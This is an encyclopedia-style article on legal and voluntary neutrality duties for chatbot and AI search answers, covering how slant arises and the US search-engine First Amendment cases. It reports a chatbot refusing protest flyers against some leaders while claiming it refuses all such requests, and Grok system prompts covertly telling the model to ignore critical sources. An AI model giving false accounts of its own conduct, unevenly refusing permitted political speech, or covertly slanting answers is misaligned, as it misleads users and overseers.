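# Neutrality and balance obligations for AI-generated answers

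## How search results and AI answers are made, and what "neutral" can mean

Neutrality and balance obligations for AI-generated answers are legal duties and voluntary company promises about whether a chatbot or an AI search summary treats sources and opinions fairly. Most of these duties are older than the technology. Some grew out of disputes over search neutrality, the idea that a search engine should rank pages by relevance alone. Others come from the law on broadcasting, consumer protection and internet hosts. All of them are now relevant to AI answers, the text a language model writes in reply to a question in a chatbot or on a search page.

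Such answers are already a routine part of searching. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 real users' queries to Google in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the list of results, for 51.5 percent of them. It did so for 93.8 percent of the researchers' queries about what particular members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in October 2026 data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026).

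### How a search engine ranks pages

Google describes three stages of search in its guide for website owners. First, programs called crawlers download pages from the web. There is no central register of pages, so crawlers find new ones by following links from known pages or by reading lists that site owners submit. Second, Google's software analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and stores the results in a very large database called the index. Google doesn't index every page. Third, when someone types a query, the software searches the index and ranks the matches using hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank.

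In *Automatically generating and ranking results*, a page for ordinary users, Google names some of its ranking signals, such as whether the query's words appear on a page and whether prominent sites link to it. Google also claims to be neutral: "Political leanings do not influence how Google ranks search results." It adds that it did not design its systems to analyse a page's viewpoint.

Human judgment still shapes search results. Google (2026) told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in February that outside raters test its results against a guide of more than 180 pages, which defines quality and relevance. Raters judge whether a page is trustworthy by the experience, expertise and authority behind it. If the pages that look authoritative on a subject mostly lean one way, the first page of results will probably lean that way too, even though the criteria are not partisan on their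 face and nobody at Google intended it.

### How a model writes an answer

Developers first pretrain a language model by gathering an enormous body of text and adjusting the model until it is good at predicting the next word. The model learns patterns in how people write rather than a store of checked facts. It is not very useful yet, so in post-training developers teach it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and keep a consistent manner, partly by asking people which outputs they prefer and rewarding the model for producing that kind.

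Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), conclude from this that there is no untouched, purely factual version of a model that a developer could return to. They wrote this in comments opposing a Federal Trade Commission proposal on AI accuracy. Although their legal argument depends on developers' choices counting as expression, their account of training is the standard one.

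Once the product is running, the company places a system prompt before the user's question. The prompt, which users usually don't see, contains standing instructions on matters such as tone, format and how to handle delicate subjects. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's prompts as an example of instructing a model to avoid subjective political questions.

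Many answers also depend on retrieval, which means fetching web pages when the question is asked so that the model can use and cite them. Google says its model may turn one question into several searches, which it calls query fan-out. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds might lead to separate searches for the best herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's November 2026 documentation on how an AI Overview is made. Google's systems first check the top-ranked results for relevance and pass snippets from them to the model, which may run further searches. The model then writes its response from what it found and links to pages that support it. Finally, Google's systems choose which of these links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse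 set of sources.

AI answers also vary by chance. A model usually picks each word at random from a range of probable ones, so, as Fisher and colleagues point out, even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a lopsided answer. The sources vary too. Grossman and colleagues ran identical queries twice and scored the overlap between the two sets of sources, with 1 meaning identical. Ordinary results scored 0.78 and AI Overviews 0.66. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", changed the AI Overviews' sources more than the ordinary results, and where the sources changed more, the text tended to change more as well.

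### One text in place of ten links

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should be raised. The reply has two paragraphs of equal length, followed by links to three sources. The first paragraph gives the case for an increase, which is that it lifts the pay of the worst-paid workers and narrows inequality. The second gives the case against, which is that some employers will cut jobs or hours and others will raise prices. Most readers would call this reply balanced.

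A list of ten links on the same question would also come in an order that a company's software had set. But the reader would see headlines from several publishers, each in its own words, and would have to open a few pages and weigh them. With the AI answer most of that work is over before the reader arrives, and these are some of the choices that went into it:

- which minimum wage the question concerns (national, state or city) and how large a rise
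- whether to give a verdict, set out both sides or decline to answer
- which views to include, given that two paragraphs leave out people who would abolish the minimum wage, vary it by region or top up low pay through the tax system instead
- which side goes first
- the words, since "job losses" and "slower hiring" leave different impressions, as do "will" and "could"
- what to search for: "minimum wage unemployment" and "minimum wage poverty" bring up different pages
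- which of the fetched pages to use, which to cite and which three to show
- what the developers rewarded in post-training, and what the system prompt contains about political questions

Even within one company, products differ widely in how often they give a verdict. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate-style questions to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model. The questions included whether robots should serve in the military and whether immigration laws need reform. In Search, 33.4 percent of the AI Overviews opened with an affirmative or negative response, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's replies. An answer that opens with "yes" may still present the other side further down, and Google has updated the model in Search since the study. But the researchers believed that both products used a similar lightweight model, so the gap seems to result more from product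 design than from what the models had learned.

AI Overviews and ordinary search results also draw on different sources. An AI Overview used about nine sources on average and displayed three by default, with the rest behind a button or icon. Of all the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the ordinary first page of results for a query, only 18 percent on average appeared in both. This low overlap shows how much selection goes on, but it is not by itself evidence of slant, a systematic lean toward one side of a disputed question. In a smaller sample, Google's ordinary results and Bing's had even less in common. An AI answer can also rest on what the model learned in training, and there may be no page to cite for that. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) lists this reliance on internal knowledge among the basic differences from older search.

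*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 11,000 real queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of the text when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered from its training alone, 1.5 percent when it searched the web, and 1.0 percent in AI Overviews. Words of certainty also became rarer, at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5 percent respectively, so the replies did not simply become more confident. But a reader who relies on words like "perhaps" to notice that a point is disputed would see fewer of them.

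Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* presents the links as a way for people to dig deeper and find a range of perspectives. But a July 2025 Pew Research Center study, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that users clicked a source inside the AI summary in only 1 percent of visits, and clicked ordinary results about half as often when a summary was present. Anita Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that control over access to online information has therefore moved from the ranking of links to two earlier points: which assistant answers first, and how it builds and attributes the answer.

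### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call a service neutral sometimes mean only that it is passive: it stores, sorts or passes on what others wrote and adds nothing of its own. A list of links is fairly passive, because its headlines and extracts come largely from the linked pages, though the search engine decides the ranking. The minimum-wage answer is much less so, because no third party wrote its two paragraphs, even if every fact in them came from one of the three cited pages. This raises the question of whether the law treats those paragraphs as the chatbot company's own content.

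Website owners usually care more about equal treatment of sources, which requires the service to apply the same criteria to every site, including its own. A search engine may still rank a careful page above a careless one under those criteria. For AI answers, equal treatment has to cover more than rank, because a model can fetch a page and ignore it, or cite a page and hardly use it. Huang and colleagues found that AI summaries underused the social media and forum pages they cited, by up to 22 percentage points on the study's measure of coverage. A link beneath the minimum-wage answer is therefore only weak evidence that the linked page shaped the text.

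Balance between opinions depends on what an answer says, wherever its material came from. The two paragraphs could be fair to both sides even if all three sources came from one publisher. A company could also treat every website alike and still produce a one-sided answer, if most of the pages that met its criteria took the same view. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach full balance. They argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a bare fact can tilt an answer. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the current share is 30 percent, some readers will take that as approval of the figure. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers can approximate neutrality by several methods, such as refusing to answer or setting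 out all reasonable views, but that each involves a trade-off.

The last meaning of "neutral" is the absence of deliberate ideological steering, which depends on what the company intended. A system prompt that told the model to make the case for a higher minimum wage sound stronger would be steering even if it barely affected readers, while an unintended lean from the training text would not. Fisher and colleagues observe that intent is hard to establish from outside. An answer alone seldom reveals it, and system prompts, instructions to raters and internal messages would be better evidence. A company can also steer a model without favoring an ideology. For example, training it to give both sides of every political question shapes the output heavily, for a purpose that most people would accept.

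John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that a state could not achieve all three at once, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025). He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably push society in some direction. In its statement about political leanings, Google claims neutrality of procedure and aim, in that its ranking does not consider viewpoint and the company does not intend to help any side. A company cannot claim the same neutrality of procedure for an AI answer that sets out the case for and against something, because the model has to sort arguments by viewpoint to write it.

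The duty not to make false claims about neutrality is separate from all four meanings of the term, and it does not oblige anyone to be neutral. A company could sell an openly partisan chatbot without breaching this duty, but might well breach it by advertising impartial answers while secretly instructing its model to favour one party. Much depends on how specific the claim is, because an investigator can test "we never promote a candidate" but can hardly test "we care about balance".

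### Accuracy and false balance

Neutrality also differs from accuracy. Every sentence of the minimum-wage answer could be true and the answer could still favor one side, for instance if the case against cited a careful estimate of job losses and the case for offered only a general remark about fairness. A service can also be neutral but inaccurate, as when it passively repeats a falsehood word for word. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but argue that accuracy makes no sense as a property of a whole language model, any more than of a search engine's algorithm. That goes a little too far, since testers can count a model's factual errors over a fixed set of questions. But that count would not settle how much weight an answer should give to low-paid workers' wages and how much to jobs.

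Balance can make an answer wrong. False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. A reply would do this if it gave one paragraph to the view that vaccines cause autism and another to the view that they do not. Fisher and colleagues, who call this "both-sidesism", count it among the risks of presenting every view.

The minimum wage is a harder case because the question has two parts. The first is whether a rise of a given size would cost jobs. That is a matter of evidence, which may favour one side more strongly for a small rise than for a large one. The second is whether higher pay for many workers would justify lost jobs for some. That is a matter of values, so equal space for both sides is easier to defend. An answer with one equal paragraph for each side mixes the two parts, and a reader cannot tell whether economists are evenly divided on the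 first or whether equal space is just the format.

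## How a balanced-looking answer can carry a slant

An answer that gives views equal space can hide a slant as well as an error. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that researchers asked ChatGPT in English and Chinese whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The Chinese reply seems more balanced when read alone, but it is also closer to the position of the Chinese government, which calls its system democratic.

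This slant could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A slant can come from the text a model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the system prompt, the pages it retrieved or the wording of the reply, and it often comes from several of these at once.

### Training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced differences of this kind to training text. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of wording with that material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that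 mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching documents in the training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, and trained separate copies further on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about similar events, and on general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text also shifted the model's answers, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news eventually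 answered no, and the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, which a casual reader might take for a careful middle position.

Companies don't disclose what they train commercial models on, so the evidence about those models is less direct. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the country's government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was about half, as chance would predict. The researchers found the same gap in the newest models available when they published. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the less free a country's press, the more prompts in its language tended to produce answers favourable to its regime.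 This is only a correlation, and the researchers base their conclusion on all six studies together.

Training text can also lean politically without government influence. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and had two other language models sort the documents by political leaning. Most documents had no leaning, and only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then asked models from the three families to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average. This result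 covers few issues and doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. Still, both the documents and the models leaned least on law and order.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that no developer can fully remove such bias. He defines bias as the degree to which an output depends on what the system already contained rather than on the input. Formally, it is the inverse of the distance between two probability distributions over outputs, one that accounts for the input and one that ignores it. If the input makes no difference, the distance is zero and the bias is infinite. This kind of bias can be harmless or even useful, but it becomes harmful when a system relies on information it ought not to use.

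Resnik argues that a language model cannot distinguish a word's meaning from incidental facts about the things it describes. He gives three statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The other two merely happen to be true at present, and it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three are patterns in text, and a model trained only to predict text has no basis for separating them. By the same reasoning, a model trained on many uses of the phrase "tax relief" cannot tell from frequency alone that one side of an argument prefers it.

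Resnik argues a position rather than reporting an experiment, and he focuses more on social stereotypes than on party politics. He grants that developers can get a model to respond with less bias, or perhaps none, when someone asks it directly, but he claims that the underlying associations remain and may emerge elsewhere.

### Human ratings and the rest of post-training

According to Resnik, human ratings replace one poorly understood set of biases with another. The first set came from an enormous number of writers, and the second comes from far fewer raters and the developers who chose and instructed them. The ratings also cannot overwrite everything the model learned earlier, because developers deliberately keep it close to its pretrained state. Otherwise, it can drift into producing gibberish that scores well.

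*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback moved toward the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who rates a model's responses. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge responses to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the responses about 27 percent higher than liberals did for emotional awareness. The researchers then trained copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from one group or the other. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings.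 Emotional awareness is quite different from a political opinion, such as a view on taxes, so the experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the trained model, but not that the model adopts their party loyalties. The seemingly technical choice of how to handle disagreements between raters also mattered. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxic output by about 53 percent more than settling each disagreement by majority vote.

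Post-training can also move a model toward the political middle. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, another small Meta model, one from before post-training and one from after. The earlier version was partisan in both directions. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument that access is a right. The later version answered every political prompt with a neutral description or a summary of the arguments.

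Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic language. Post-training reduced the range of the 84 prompts along this direction to less than a quarter of what it had been, but did not remove the direction. She warns that a system that guessed a user's party and tailored its answers to it could bring back the partisan text. She studied one small model from 2024, and larger models may behave differently.

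This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues, who found that the post-training data of one model family, OLMo 3, was even more lopsided than its pretraining data, and that the model still favoured left-leaning policies afterwards. But they made their models agree or disagree with each statement, while Tam let hers write freely. Tam thinks that forced choices may account for much of the left lean in earlier studies. Perhaps post-training mostly teaches a model to write in a balanced way, and its preferences show again when it can't.

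### The system prompt

A change to the system prompt can alter political answers within hours, without retraining. The clearest examples are three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had not sought approval, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission about the May change as an example of direct control over a model, in contrast to the indirect influence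 they found in training text.

In the third and worst incident, in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI traced the posts to an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

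In May and July the results were so strange or offensive that users noticed at once. The February instruction is a better example of how a prompt could slant an answer that looks balanced. A reply written under it could have cited several respectable sources and presented two sides, and a reader would have had no way to tell that it left out a whole class of criticism.

### Retrieved sources

Retrieval can narrow an answer in a similar way even if nobody has told the model to ignore anything. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus* (2025), Vogler, Udris and colleagues at the University of Zurich put German and French questions about current events to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, and collected 5,313 citations. Most of the citations were to journalism, 73.2 percent for ChatGPT and 66.5 percent for Perplexity. The outlets were mostly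 reputable, which should reassure anyone who expects chatbots to rely on propaganda sites.

Although 44 percent of the questions were explicitly about Switzerland, Swiss sources made up only 22.2 percent of ChatGPT's citations and 33.1 percent of Perplexity's. British and American sources made up 39 percent of ChatGPT's citations, even though none of the questions were in English. When the researchers asked what the Swiss army would spend new money on, ChatGPT cited Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and the *Independent*, among others. Perplexity instead relied heavily on sources from Switzerland's neighbours, citing mostly French sources for questions in French and German ones for questions in German.

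Vogler and colleagues worry that Swiss readers get an outsider's view of their own politics. They recorded the type and country of each source, not its political leaning, so their figures can't show that the answers favoured a party. But a voter in Geneva and a voter in Zurich could ask Perplexity the same question and get answers based on the press of two different foreign countries. Neither would learn this from the text, though the links would give a hint.

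### The final wording

A reply can be entirely true and still favor one side, as the minimum-wage answer does. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give an example: "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims." Swapping the two halves keeps the facts the same but makes the speaker look better.

The main experiment used matched requests about subjects from opposite political sides, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity under ten headings, from abuse in churches to political authoritarianism. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, criticized particular laws and movements instead, and added that most Muslims should not be blamed for them. The reply about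 Islam is reasonable, and the attack on Christianity also ended with a qualification, so the difference in treatment becomes plain only when the two are compared.

The researchers had another model look for 38 such techniques, including caveats attached to one side only and harsher scrutiny of one side's claims. On a scale where 100 percent means the two answers in every pair got the same rhetorical treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the existing commercial models, at 47.4 percent. These scores call for some caution because GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and because two subjects may deserve different treatment if the facts about them differ. Further training on roughly a thousand prompts raised the score of an open model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, so the unevenness is at least partly fixable.

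Wording also affects which questions an answer presents as settled. "It depends on how you define democracy" presents as open a question that the English reply had treated as more or less settled. The same phrase might be exactly right for a different subject. Readers need some knowledge of the subject to tell whether the phrase is appropriate, and people often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

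### Whether slanted answers change minds

Several experiments suggest that chatbots can shift users' political views. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three chatbots over five exchanges. Nobody had instructed the chatbots to persuade, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

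In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. The versions differed only in an instruction that participants could not see. Participants then formed opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and divided a city budget among public services. Those who had talked to a slanted version moved toward its position, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

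The best-known experiment on whether people notice a slant used a writing assistant rather than a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their opinions shifted towards that answer, and most of them did not notice the bias.

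All three studies measured opinions soon after a single session, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of ordinary use. Chatbots may also benefit voters. Ceron and colleagues cite a British study which estimated that about 13 percent of eligible voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. The study also found that conversational AI improved political knowledge about as much as web search did.

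### Intended and unintended slant

The Chinese newspaper scripts show that one slant can involve several intentions. Officials wrote them to influence newspaper readers. The AI companies presumably collected them because they were free and plentiful. Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on chatbots has so far been unintentional. They wrote on their blog, as ABC News reported, that they had found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence AI output. They worry that governments will try now that the route is known.

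The Associated Press story was mainly about a different study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which shows how hard it is to infer intent from answers. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). Five repetitions of each produced 13,524 responses. The models refused requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14 percent of the time for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones.

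Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In one refusal it wrote that it could not produce a protest flyer against the crown prince "or any other specific political leader", although it did so for Trump and King Charles. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not a reliable guide to the cause.

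The Board could not establish the cause either, but it lists biases in training data, interactions between training methods, and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. The standing instructions of the consumer chatbots probably did not produce the gap, because the Board reached the models through developer access, used its own two-sentence system prompt and turned off the cloud providers' optional filters.

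The results also don't quite fit the explanation that models simply follow foreign censorship rules. Taiwan has free speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers against its president. When asked for opinions, the models declined equally often for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments, but often because of the danger to the protester. That advice is sensible for someone in Riyadh but much less so for someone in Brisbane. A developer who trained a model to be careful about people's safety could have unintentionally made it less likely to support criticism of autocrats.

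A regulation against deliberate distortion would not cover such a case. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, similarly says that the Federal Trade Commission's concern about companies secretly training models to distort answers is speculative, but that the Board's findings are a different and real problem. After the Grok incidents, the Commission's concern may be less speculative than he suggests, although xAI described the changes in February and May as unauthorised.

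Some of the models the Board tested showed little or no gap. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks about either group of countries. GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent for the permissive countries and 24 percent for the restrictive ones. Here too, we cannot tell from the answers whether the developers had found and corrected an imbalance or there had never been one.

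## Editorial freedom and the American search cases

A regulator in the United States probably couldn't order a company to make its answers neutral, even if it could prove the company had slanted them on purpose, because the First Amendment prevents the government from dictating what private speakers include in their speech. The same limit applies to judges in private lawsuits, since a court order or an award of damages is also an act of government. Website owners, activists and the state of Ohio have all asked American courts to make search engines treat pages fairly, and the courts have refused.

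### The search cases

Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that placed its clients' advertisements and links on sites that Google ranked highly. A link from such a site raises the ranking of the page it points to. Google decided that this trade undermined PageRank, its score for a web page's importance, and lowered the scores of Search King's own sites. Search King sued for interference with its contracts and asked the court to order Google to restore the scores.

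A federal judge ruled against Search King in January 2003, as Samson recounts in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*. The judge held that a PageRank is an opinion about a page's significance, and that the First Amendment protects it unless someone can prove it false. Google conceded that it had deliberately lowered the scores below what its algorithm would normally have produced, but the judge didn't think this made them false. The court dismissed the case in May. Reason's *Google News* (2003) quoted the judge as saying there was "no conceivable way to prove" that a site's relative significance was false.

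KinderStart, a directory and search engine for parents, brought a broader case in California after Google gave it a PageRank of zero and its traffic collapsed. It argued that Google Search had become a public forum, which would bind Google to the First Amendment like a government, and it also alleged monopolisation and defamation. Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the case in March 2007. He held that Google is a private company however much the public relies on it, that a free search service was not a market under antitrust law, and that a score Google invented has no true value and so cannot be proved false. He dismissed the case mostly because KinderStart's claims were weak, rather than because of any right of Google's. In 2020, in *Prager University v. Google*, a federal appeals court likewise held that YouTube is private and not bound by the First Amendment, despite its wide public use.

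Christopher Langdon ran one website that accused North Carolina officials of fraud and another that criticised the Chinese government. When search companies refused his advertisements, he asked a Delaware court to order the companies to run them and to rank his sites honestly. The court refused in 2007. According to *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012), the court relied on Google's and Microsoft's free-speech rights in refusing to order them to list his site prominently.

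In *Zhang v. Baidu.com Inc*, Judge Jesse Furman (2014) found the reasoning in *Search King* and *Langdon* somewhat sparse and set out his own much more fully. New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China had sued Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, for $16 million. They alleged that Baidu breached civil rights laws by blocking their work from its US search results at the Chinese government's request.

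Furman relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Hurley* (1995) it allowed the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston to exclude a gay and lesbian group, although the organisers had let in nearly everyone else and had no single message. Furman reasoned that a search engine similarly selects and arranges other people's material, and he dismissed the suit.

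The plaintiffs accused Baidu of deliberately favouring some political ideas over others, and Furman held that the First Amendment protects exactly this kind of choice, whether or not Baidu made it to please China. This creates a problem for anyone suing over political slant, because stronger evidence that a company intended the slant also strengthens its defence. IBTimes UK's *China's Baidu Wins US Lawsuit over Censored Search Results* reported the plaintiffs' lawyer's complaint that the court was allowing "the suppression of free speech, in the name of free speech".

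But Furman expressly left open whether antitrust law could apply to search engines' results and whether a search engine could be liable for false statements about how it ranks pages.

### Ohio's common-carrier suit

Ohio tried to avoid the free-speech problem by arguing that Google Search was not speech. In June 2021 the state's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a court to declare it a common carrier, a business such as a ferry or a railway that must serve everyone without unfair discrimination. He complained that Google favoured its own products in its results. The suit got further than most, as a county judge refused to dismiss it in 2022 (Ohio Attorney General, *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit*, 2022). The same judge ruled for Google in August 2025 after seeing the evidence, and Ohio's Court of Appeals upheld that ruling on June 8, 2026.

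The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) quotes the decision at length. Under Ohio law, a common carrier must transport other people's property or passengers and offer to serve the public indifferently. The state compared Google to a telephone company. The judges answered that a telephone company delivers a caller's words unaltered, whereas Google responds to a query by creating a new page, which they called "curation and synthesis, not carriage." Courts have traditionally enforced the duty to serve the public indifferently by checking that a carrier's prices are reasonable. Google charges searchers nothing, so a court would have to supervise the content and order of the results instead.

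The judges agreed that Google is "the de facto gateway to information" for many Ohioans. They thought concern about its power might justify a narrow law on transparency or demonstrable harms, but that only a legislature could make one. They warned that even then, declaring Google a common carrier would trigger First Amendment scrutiny rather than avoid it. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, doubts that Ohio will keep litigating now that Yost has left office.

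Federal courts reached similar conclusions that year. In *Richards v. Google LLC*, Judge Michael Urbanski (2026) rejected a Virginia man's claim that Google had buried his religious website to please the Vatican, and held that Google does not carry anything in the sense that common carriage requires. In January the Ninth Circuit ruled that Google was not a common carrier under California law even when it ran Gmail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). Email resembles carriage much more than search does, so after that ruling the argument that search engines are common carriers is unlikely to succeed.

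The common carrier label fits an AI answer even less well than it fits search results, because less of the answer reaches the reader as a publisher wrote it. Goldman jokes that a second round of lawsuits may now claim that AI Overviews are common carriers.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

None of the search cases reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Its closest ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing users' posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws in their entirety.

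The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as private messages. Justice Elena Kagan also explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Choosing, ordering and labelling other people's posts is expression, she wrote, even if a platform accepts nearly all of them and nobody mistakes the posts for its own views. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a government "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market." Five other justices joined her on the general principles, and four of them also joined her in applying those principles to Texas.

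Her reasoning covered feeds that apply the companies' written standards on topics such as hate speech and vaccine misinformation. In a footnote, she excluded feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the whole opinion, listed Google Search among the functions that would need separate analysis.

Barrett also considered moderation by AI. If people decide to remove posts that support a candidate and write software to find them, she reasoned, the software carries out their choice. But she asked whether any human has chosen to exclude a viewpoint if a platform's owners just tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and the model determines what that means. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and two others, asked whether a decision that even the programmers can't explain is as expressive as an editor's. Neither justice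 gave an answer, and both were writing about software that sorts people's posts rather than software that writes its own text.

### The argument and the objections to it

Put together, these cases make an argument against court-ordered neutrality with three premises:

1. Ranking pages expresses a judgment.
2. The First Amendment protects judgments about what to present to an audience.
3. The state may not override protected judgments to produce a better balance of views.

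Volokh and Falk, whose paper Google commissioned, compare search engines to other selectors to defend the claim that ranking expresses a judgment. A newspaper editor decides which agency stories to run, and the *Drudge Report* decides which articles to link to and in what order. A search engine makes similar decisions about what users will find interesting and valuable. It does so through software, but people wrote the software.

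Critics answer that a ranking is the output of a functional product, more like a scale reading than a newspaper column. *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that PageRank reflects no particular person's judgment, unless one counts the combined judgment of everyone who writes web pages. Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google had patented PageRank and that its inventors had presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could invent an opinion. The legal scholars Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale, whose work Furman discussed, argued that search engines are infrastructure for reaching publishers, not publishers themselves.

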